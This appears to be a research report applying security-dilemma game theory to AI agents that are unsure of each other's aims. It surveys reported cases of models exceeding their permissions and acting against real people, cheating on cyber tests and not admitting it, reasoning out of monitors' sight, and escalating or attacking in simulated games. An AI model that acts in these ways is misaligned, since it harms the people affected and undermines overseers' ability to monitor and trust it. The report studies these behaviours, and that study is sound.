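| **Motives stay fixed** | Developers replace models, and principals change instructions | Old evidence loses value | Published tests and inference |
| **Players know their own type** | An agent may not know what its work is for | Assurances mean less | Published examples and inference |
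| **Exploitation hurts, and striking first pays** | Backups limit some losses, while speed rewards the first to act | Could go either way | Inference |
| **Misread acts may stay hidden** | Shared logs could reveal them | Favours peace | Inference |
| **Players remember the past** | Designers decide how much an agent remembers | Fewer grudges, more exploitation | Inference |
| **Types are independent** | Copies of one model share its dispositions | Favours peace between copies | Inference |
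| **Nobody can see motives directly** | Inspectors can partly see them | Favours peace, but less than it did | Published tests |

### Motives that change with the model and the principal

An agent's motives can change suddenly when a new model replaces the old one. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will exceed its permissions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked something other than its authorised target in 48 percent of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in the public product. GPT-6 Astra never did. Overstepping in a test is different from greed, but a counterpart that judged the new model by the old one's record would be far too suspicious, or far too trusting if the change had been for the worse.

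A company can replace the model behind an agent without telling the agents that deal with it, whereas a change of government is public. As with governments whose motives may change, the rational response is for those agents to gradually return their trust towards the average for agents in general. If an agent could prove which version it was running, others could keep using what they had learned about that version. Agents would also need to notice when the others were still learning, because, as Garrido-Merchán points out, a learner may treat other agents as a fixed part of its surroundings only if they stay the same.

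An agent's motives depend on its principal as well as its model. Suppose 95 percent of models are peaceful, 80 percent of principals give peaceful instructions, and an agent is a security seeker only if it has both a peaceful model and peaceful instructions. Mistrust should then be 24 percent. Most of that is due to the principals, and changing the model would not reduce that part.

The models also assume that players know their own motives, but an AI agent may misunderstand its principal's motives. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help someone plan to make a coworker unhappy, but it described the likely tactics to someone who claimed to be the coworker's intended victim. It had no way to tell whether that person was sincere. Likewise, an agent that sincerely believes it is protecting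 a network might be preparing an attack for its principal. Its assurances would be honest but worthless, and even a perfect inspection of the agent would reveal nothing wrong.

Mattsson and colleagues also prove a more general result for a class of contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If an AI system's public advice always lets the defender find its best strategy, an attacker with at least as much computing ability can use that advice to find its own. Such advice resembles the weapons in Jervis's most dangerous world, where others cannot tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack.

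### What an agent can lose, and what it gains by acting first

Some fear of unfamiliar agents is justified. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, paused its riskiest cyber tests in 2026 after agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the industry. The people targeted could have been harmed whether or not the agents had anything like greedy motives.

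It is less clear what an agent itself has to lose, because it may not care about its own survival and its principal can often restore it from a backup. The principal can still lose money, secrets or control of a computer system, and restoring the agent does not make a leaked secret private again. In the running example, if backups reduced the loss from exploitation from 1 to 0.25, the highest mistrust compatible with peace would rise from one third to two thirds.

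Speed has the opposite effect. If a successful first move nearly always decided the matter, raising g to 0.9, the limit would fall to 29 percent even with the backups. Software can also act so fast that two agents have to choose before either has seen what the other did, and they would then lose the benefit of moving in turn. A platform could restore that benefit by making each agent wait for the other's reply. All of this is inference from the models, since it depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

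### Shared records and misread acts

Much of what an agent does leaves a digital record. If two agents kept a log that both could read and neither could alter, they would argue less about what happened. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army, who observed that each side in a conflict starts the story with the other's offence, so that "everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence". With reliable timestamps, the two agents could at least establish who acted first.

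A record of the agents' acts would not establish what those acts meant. It may show that an agent copied a file, but not whether the agent was making a backup or stealing. In the repeated games, making misreadings public also helps more reliably than making them rarer. So each agent would have to record both its own acts and how it interpreted the other's.

A greedy agent could abuse this arrangement by attacking and then claiming it had misread something. The log would be more convincing if a neutral system recorded the agent's interpretation before the agent responded.

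### Memory by design

A language model carries nothing over between sessions unless the surrounding software stores it, so designers can choose how much an agent remembers. Short memories produced cycles of conflict in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, where players remembered the other side's last opening move, but an agent that forgets everything behaves differently.

Suppose two security seekers move in turn, with a mistrust of 0.2 and a 10 percent chance of misreading restraint. If neither remembers earlier rounds, whichever opens the next round returns to a mistrust of 0.2 and holds back. A misreading then causes a fight only in the round in which it happens, so the two fight 10 percent of the time, less than half as often as they would with short memories.

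An agent with no memory of earlier sessions holds back at the start of each one, so a greedy counterpart exploits it every time. Forgetting also works only if the agent's starting level of mistrust is below the limit for cooperation. An agent that starts every session above that limit never cooperates, so it never learns anything that would lower its mistrust.

### Whether copies of a model can trust each other

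When two agents run on the same AI model, each can examine its own dispositions and expect the other to share them, which is a kind of evidence that two governments never have. Security-dilemma models usually assume that a player can learn nothing about the other's type from its own, and that assumption fails here.

The clue covers only what the copies share. In the earlier example, where mistrust was 24 percent, a peaceful agent that learned it was facing a copy could rule out a greedy model but not a greedy principal, so its mistrust would fall only to 20 percent. It would also need proof that the other agent was a copy, because a greedy agent would claim to be one.

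Copies might also recover from mistakes more easily. An agent that holds back and is then attacked could consider how it would have interpreted its own behaviour from the other side. If it would have seen an attack, the other agent may have innocently made the same mistake. This works only if the agent knows roughly what the other one saw.

Even if two agents were certain of each other's motives, each would still have to predict what the other will do. Exact copies with identical information might reason that they must make the same choice, and choose peace because peace for both is better than war for both. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent may treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. In practice, copies usually have different instructions and information, and their output is often partly random.

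A principal may not want its agent to cooperate too readily with a copy that works for somebody else, since the two could settle a dispute in a way that harms the principal. Developers already consider contact between agents, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on unintended communication between them.

### Inspecting an agent's motives

The models rely on costly signals because governments cannot directly inspect a foreign leader's motives. An AI agent's motives may be partly open to inspection. If so, a security-seeking agent could reassure others without giving up anything it needs for its safety.

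The inspection would not have to be very good. Suppose it passes 95 percent of security seekers, both sides see the results, and peace requires mistrust of at most one third. If mistrust starts at 40 percent, a pass is reassuring enough if the inspection catches at least 29 percent of greedy agents. It would have to catch 68 percent if mistrust started at 60 percent, and 88 percent if it started at 80 percent.

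Asking an agent about its conduct is the simplest kind of inspection and one of the weakest, because an agent's word, like the kaiser's, is cheap talk. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks, most of them would not admit it when asked. AISI warns that its figures are lower bounds, because its checks may have missed some cases.

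The program code that runs a modern AI model doesn't reveal much about the model's motives either. They depend on its weights, billions of numbers set during training that nobody can read like a list of instructions. Researchers can still learn something by studying the activity inside the model. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI is likely to change. In a personal comment on that work in May 2026, Taylor judged that investigators can usually find a hidden goal that designers have given a model, if the model is aware of the goal. Taylor added that finding such goals may be easier now than it will be later.

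An agent's written reasoning has been the most convenient evidence of its motives. Many models work through a problem in ordinary language before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that overseers could read this text for signs of an intention to misbehave, but warned that the method was imperfect and might not remain available. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced agent check another's actions and reasoning. So agents already read each other's reasoning, though usually on behalf of whoever operates both.

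This evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published for AISI in December, reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. One reason is that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed about six minutes at most.

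Developers and outside researchers had noticed the same trend. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, although its two measures only approximate monitorability. The ability to reason without writing improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, so it comes with general progress.

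A fairly direct inference is that this makes reassurance between agents harder. Suppose mistrust starts at 40 percent, and 95 percent of security seekers and 20 percent of greedy agents pass an inspection of their reasoning. A pass then lowers mistrust to 12 percent. If the share of greedy agents that pass rises to 80 percent, a pass lowers mistrust only to 36 percent, which is above the limit. Two security seekers would then fight even though both had passed, and a calibrated agent would be right to discount the result.

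A company that let a rival inspect its model's weights would risk theft and might reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit, so the inspection itself could make misplaced trust more harmful. A neutral body could avoid this by examining both models in private and publishing only its conclusions. AISI already tests models from several developers before release, but it does so to protect the public, not to reassure other agents. The agents would still need proof that the model they were dealing with was the one the inspectors had examined.

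The principal's instructions may be easier to check than the model, because people usually write them in plain language. Two principals could show each other their agents' instructions, if they could prove that there were no others.

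## Models and experiments with AI agents unsure of each other's aims

Most claims about AI agents in a security dilemma are inferred from models of states. A few researchers have studied the subject more directly, by programming artificial players to reason about each other's motives, modelling countries close to building very powerful AI, or putting language models into games where either side can attack.

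### Civilisations that reason about each other

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates two civilisations in space that cannot communicate. Each one's technology improves over time, which lets it see and strike further. At every step, one civilisation chosen at random can attack, hide how advanced it is, or do nothing. An attack destroys a weaker target within reach and fails against a stronger one.

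A civilisation's payoff falls by 1 if the other destroys it. A "weakly universalist" civilisation loses 0.1 if it attacks, because it dislikes destroying others, while a "selfish" one loses nothing by attacking. Even the selfish one gains only safety from an attack, so it is closer to a security seeker without scruples than to a greedy type.

The civilisations also differ in how deeply they reason. At level 1, a civilisation assumes that the other acts at random. At level 2, it assumes that the other reasons at level 1. The main test is whether a strong civilisation attacks a weaker one that may soon overtake it. Selfish civilisations always attacked at both levels. Weakly universalist ones behaved as follows:

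| Strong civilisation's reasoning and beliefs | How often it attacks |
|---|---|
| **Level 1** | More often the surer it is that the other will overtake it |
| **Level 2, sure that the other is weakly universalist** | Never |
| **Level 2, sees a 50% chance that the other is selfish** | 14 to 23% of the time if it is at least 75% sure that the other will overtake it, and rarely or never otherwise |

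Deeper reasoning therefore stopped the attacks, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. A level 1 civilisation fears that a rival acting at random might attack. A level 2 civilisation sees that a universalist rival, once ahead, would gain nothing by attacking a weaker neighbour. Doubt about the rival's motives brought some attacks back. The weaker civilisation also hid 31 to 50 percent of the time with that doubt, compared with at most 8 percent without it.

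The evidence for the attacks is weak because each of these rates has a margin of error of almost 25 percentage points. Kuusela and Roy also ran the test with doubtful motives only at level 2, so the results can't show whether deeper reasoning makes mistrust more dangerous.

Deep reasoning can also lead agents to read intentions into random or harmless behaviour. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon summarises simulations in which agents that modelled others' thinking in more depth made this mistake, though they were better at seeing through bluffs. Alon's remedy is an agent that notices when its predictions fail and switches to a fixed policy. In games where the players' interests partly conflict, that policy is to stop cooperating for good. Like the threat to arm forever, it could turn one misreading into permanent conflict.

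### When an agent cannot know who else is there

Kuusela and Roy's civilisations know there are only two of them. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) studies an agent that can never be sure it has found everyone nearby, as on an open computer network. The agent wants to survive as long as possible. It has located one neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither. An unnoticed third party might punish a strike or help an agent that held back.

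Even against a known aggressor, this possibility limits the case for striking first. In Dam's example, the neighbour will attack at every opportunity. Over three steps, the agent can expect to last 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, provided that nobody else acts. Striking is better by 0.72 steps. If a hidden agent does act, it could make striking worse by up to 0.9 steps. Striking is therefore sure to be the better bet only if the chance that a hidden agent acts is at most

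0.72/(0.72 + 0.9) = 44.5 percent.

Over two hundred further steps, the limit falls to about 4 percent, because a hidden helper or enemy has more time to make a difference. Dam proves that if a hidden agent could be near enough to respond at once, the limit is below 50 percent for any choice. Ruling out help from hidden agents can raise the limit for collaboration to almost 100 percent, but the limit for a strike stays below 50 percent.

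These limits describe the worst case. An agent that sees a 60 percent chance of a hidden witness may still do best to strike if it has reason to think the witness would not mind. Dam shows only that a recommendation based on the neighbour alone is incomplete, and does not recommend either attack or restraint. In the basic game, witnesses who punish attackers would reduce g, the payoff from striking first. With l = 1, reducing g from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the highest mistrust compatible with peace from 33 to 44 percent.

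Witnesses do not always make restraint the better choice, though. In another of Dam's examples, an agent that strikes reveals itself to a weak enemy, which attacks at once. A stronger enemy then looks for a target elsewhere, because the agent may already have been destroyed. The agent therefore survives longer than if it had not struck.

### Telling an accident from an intention

A neighbour's attack may also be a mistake. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) simulated agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which an intended move sometimes turned into its opposite. One agent design took every move at face value, while the other treated the partner's intention as hidden and used Bayes' rule to infer whether a hostile move was deliberate.

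After a single hostile move, the agent should think it was probably a slip only if its prior confidence that the partner meant to cooperate was higher than the share of moves that come out as intended. If 5 percent of moves go wrong, the agent needs to have been more than 95 percent confident. If 1 percent do, it needs to have been more than 99 percent confident. As in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a hostile move is harder to forgive when mistakes are rarer.

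Agents that inferred intentions did better against a simple partner that copied the other's last move. When two of them met, they cooperated well only if mistakes were rare:

| Moves that go wrong | Confidence that the partner will keep cooperating for one round | Confidence for five rounds | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 79% | 80% |
| 10% | 91% | 61% | 60% |
| 15% | 76% | 26% | 25% |

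These agents plan five rounds ahead and retaliate once they think the partner will probably turn hostile within that time. They can still tell slips from hostility very well, even when 15 percent of moves go wrong. But retaliation is deliberate, and the partner correctly reads it that way. Each side's accurate inference then gives the other a further reason for hostility.

This seems to contradict Acemoglu and Wolitzky, who found that two security seekers reach lasting peace if both know about every mistake. Here, too, both agents see the actual moves, and each knows what it intended. But exploiting a cooperative partner pays in a prisoner's dilemma, so these agents are not security seekers, and their intentions can change from round to round. When Mahadew and Shock repeated the test with a stag hunt, cooperation fell gradually instead of collapsing as mistakes became more common, and inferring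 intentions made little difference. Their stag-hunt payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are equivalent to g = 0.5 and l = 0.5, the same as Schelling's. The spiral they found is therefore mainly a danger for agents that can gain from exploitation.

### When a state is about to gain a decisive advantage

In the coming years, one country might seem close to building AI that would let it overpower every rival, and its rivals might attack to prevent this. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use such an advantage to destroy their independence. They think the advantage may not be possible, but a rival that believes in it may still be frightened enough to attack.

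In their model, State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and State B knows only how likely each type is. Both know that A will gain the advantage unless B stops it. A first sends a signal, which may reduce its own payoff. B then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If B does not, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it. If A used it, B would lose V, which is larger than c. An aggressive A would gain D, while a restrained A would gain nothing.

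If the signal tells B nothing and nothing restrains A, B should go to war when its mistrust is above c/V. If domination by A would be five times as bad for B as a war, this threshold is 20 percent.

A cannot prove its good intentions by giving something up in advance. A restrained A would sacrifice up to c to avoid a war, while an aggressive A would sacrifice up to c + D, because peace would also give it the chance to dominate. The aggressive A will therefore match any sacrifice a restrained A is willing to make. The same problem arises in Kydd's reassurance game when the greedy type has more to gain by waiting.

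Suppose A incurs a penalty only if it uses its advantage. If the penalty is larger than D, even an aggressive A will hold back, so B no longer needs to know A's type.

A penalty that large is hard to find. Voters may not punish leaders for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries may be unable to punish a state that can overpower them. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. But advanced AI might make the United States so rich that it could easily bear the loss, or so powerful that it could take the chips back by force.

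Patell and Guest add that A's motives may change. If a restrained A might turn aggressive before it gains the advantage, B will hold back only if the chance of this is at most c/V. They present this as a weakness of penalties too, but their calculation applies only when B relies on a signal that reveals A's type. A penalty large enough to stop an aggressive state will also stop a restrained state that turns aggressive. It fails only if A comes to value domination more than expected when the penalty was set.

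In practice, B would also be unsure whether the advantage is possible and whether A will get it. Suppose B puts these chances at 70 percent each, and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A would abuse the advantage. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 29 percent, which is above the limit of 20 percent. Lowering the last estimate from 60 to 40 percent would bring the risk just under the limit, so A would not have to prove that it is harmless. Patell and Guest therefore think that several modest measures together might prevent a war. Examples include training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and giving Congress more control over first strikes.

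Countries may also be unsure how advanced their rivals' technology is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each can go faster by neglecting safety, and an accident would hurt both. If they learn each other's capabilities, they may relax because one is far ahead, or take more risks because they are close. Openness makes the race safer on the whole unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. An inspection meant to reveal a rival's motives could therefore do harm in a close race if it also revealed the rival's progress.

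### Language models told to play a state

In the best-known experiment with language models in crises, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight imaginary countries. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), arms races developed quickly even from a neutral start, and all five models escalated although they had peaceful options. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the prompts cast the models as military or foreign-policy decision-makers, and that another model generated the consequences of their actions. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old.

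*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that frontier models reason in sophisticated ways in simulated nuclear crises. However, such reasoning does not guarantee restraint.

These results are relevant to governments that might ask a model for advice in a crisis, but they are weaker evidence of how models would act on their own behalf. A model told to play a president may imitate the presidents in its training data, and much writing about nuclear crises is about escalation. In open-ended simulations like Rivera's, it is also hard to say how much each side values each outcome, so nobody can calculate whether a rational player would have escalated too.

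### Language models that are not playing a state

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a more abstract game. The prompt told each model only that it was one of two agents in a repeated strategic game and could attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game. The best outcome was to attack an agent that did nothing, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and the worst was to do nothing while the other attacked. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games of every version:

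| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| **Two agents, number of periods unknown** | 65% |
| **Three agents** | 81% |
| **Two agents who know that there are ten periods** | 100% |
| **Two agents who can send messages** | 42.5% |

Chupilkin reads these results as support for standard theories about conflict, but two of them may have simpler explanations. The war rate in the first version is consistent with each agent attacking about 41 percent of the time. At that rate, adding a third agent would raise the share of games with an attack to about 79 percent. The three-agent result is therefore weak evidence that the agents became more afraid, although the models differed a lot in aggressiveness, so the true effect of numbers alone is probably smaller than this calculation suggests.

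Agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, and nearly all the attacks in this version came in the first period, before anyone had read anything. Most of the reduction in attacks that seemed to come from messages must therefore have come from the prospect of talking or from the different wording of the prompt.

This game also leaves out the central problem of the security dilemma, which is uncertainty about the other side's motives. Both agents know that each prefers exploiting the other to mutual peace. In the terms of the basic game, both are greedy. The experiment therefore cannot test the effect of mistrust. It also gives no numerical payoffs, so there is no limit to compare the results with.

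Other researchers have given language models numerical stag hunts. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four agents each send a one-word message and then choose. All get 10 if everyone hunts stag, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare is always worth 3. Hunting stag is the better choice if there is at least a 30 percent chance that the other three will do the same. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses ten agents, with 20 for a successful stag hunt and 12 for a hare. For stag to be the better choice there, an agent has to be 60 percent sure that all nine others will hunt it. If the others choose independently, each must be about 94 percent likely to hunt stag.

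*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) comes closest to varying mistrust, since it changes the number of agents whose reports are corrupted. But it keeps the payoffs fixed, and in all three games hunting hare yields no higher payoff when the others hunt stag than when they don't, so there is no advantage in striking first.

Agents may also attack for reasons other than fear. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed pairs of agents in a simulated world where they were running out of energy and could share it or take it by force. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and five other models never did. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 17 percent. These figures appear to come from only six trials for each model and prompt, so they are very rough. Still, the large drop suggests that a model's behaviour in an obvious game may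 be a poor guide to its behaviour on real tasks.

### An experiment that would test the theory

None of these experiments with language models varies both mistrust and the first-strike advantage, so they cannot show whether behaviour changes with them as the theory predicts. A suitable test would be cheap. Each agent would receive the payoffs of a security seeker or a greedy type, know only its own, and know how common greedy types are. The experimenter would then vary this share and the payoffs separately:

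| First-strike advantage (g) | Second-strike disadvantage (l) | 5% greedy | 20% greedy | 50% greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Peace possible | Peace possible | Peace possible |
| 0.5 | 1 | Peace possible | Peace possible | Attack |
| 0.9 | 1 | Peace possible | Attack | Attack |
| 0.5 | 4 | Peace possible | Attack | Attack |

The table shows what two rational security seekers would do. Where peace is possible, they might still fight because each expects the other to. The clearest support for the theory would be a sharp rise in attacks once mistrust passes the limit, which differs for each set of payoffs. With 100 games in each of the 12 conditions, an attack rate near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

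Before choosing, each agent should also estimate how likely the other is to attack. If agents attack too often, the estimates would show whether they overestimate the danger or respond badly to a correct estimate. In some games, as in the button experiments with people, the other agent should be unable to attack, to measure how many attacks are not caused by fear.

Experiments should also give the agents real work to do. Two agents could share a server while working for different principals, with each able to lock the other out. Repeating the experiment with the same payoffs, but presented as a crisis between two nuclear powers, would show how much of the aggression comes from role-playing a state.
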